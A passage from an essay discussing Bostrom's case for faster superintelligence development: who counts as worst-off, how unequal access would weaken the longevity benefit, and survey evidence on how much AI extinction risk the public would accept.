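- People who have lived few years so far are worst off. This favours the young, but he rejects it. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let one of them live to 50, he thinks the younger has no stronger claim.
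- People whose whole lives will be short are worst off. In rich countries this again favours speed, because today's children can expect to live longer than today's 80-year-olds.
- Dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. This favours considerably longer delays, since a failed launch would rob the young of a full life and the old would gain little from success.

He thinks the last answer confuses old age with the illnesses that usually come with it, which superintelligence might cure. As evidence that old people value their lives, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

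Bostrom doesn't calculate how much giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. He also judges who is badly off by how their lives would go without AI. But if a launch fails, a five-year-old who dies in it has had a far shorter life than a pensioner who dies waiting for AI. Someone who judges by these outcomes and gives priority to the shortest lives could therefore want more caution.

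The argument also depends on the benefits reaching the people it is meant to help. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise by about four hours (own calculation). Less extreme inequality would also weaken the argument.

### What risk would the public accept?

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample how large a risk of extinction they would accept in return for much longer lives. Häggström guesses that most people would reject even a 1% risk and find the question absurd.

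Surveys suggest that the public wants AI to carry very little risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet the safety standards of aviation. According to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), the survey had 933 participants, and experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that of commercial flying, which kills about 150 people a year. If that ratio applied to yearly deaths, AI would kill at least 600,000 people a year, or about 1% of ordinary mortality (own calculation). People seem to demand far more safety from a new technology than they get from nature. But we can't tell from a question about standards how they would answer if the same technology might cure their illness.

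Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly notes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The drug is a doubtful example, because a dying patient might well accept a 10% risk for a cure. A healthy person would not, and most people alive today are closer to that person than to Bostrom's heart patient.

It is also unclear how much people want the very long lives that Bostrom's results depend on. National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* found that 61% of Americans surveyed would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could, but 64% would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline. This suggests that many people value health more than length, though it isn't a rejection of Bostrom's bargain, since superintelligence might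 offer both. The wording of the question also matters, as more people want a longer life when good health is guaranteed, according to the LessWrong discussion *My hobby running deranged surveys*.

Voters can also think extinction likely without making it a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may have given an answer they don't take seriously, and others may feel that their vote can't change anything, so the poll doesn't show that these voters accept the risk, despite the headline.
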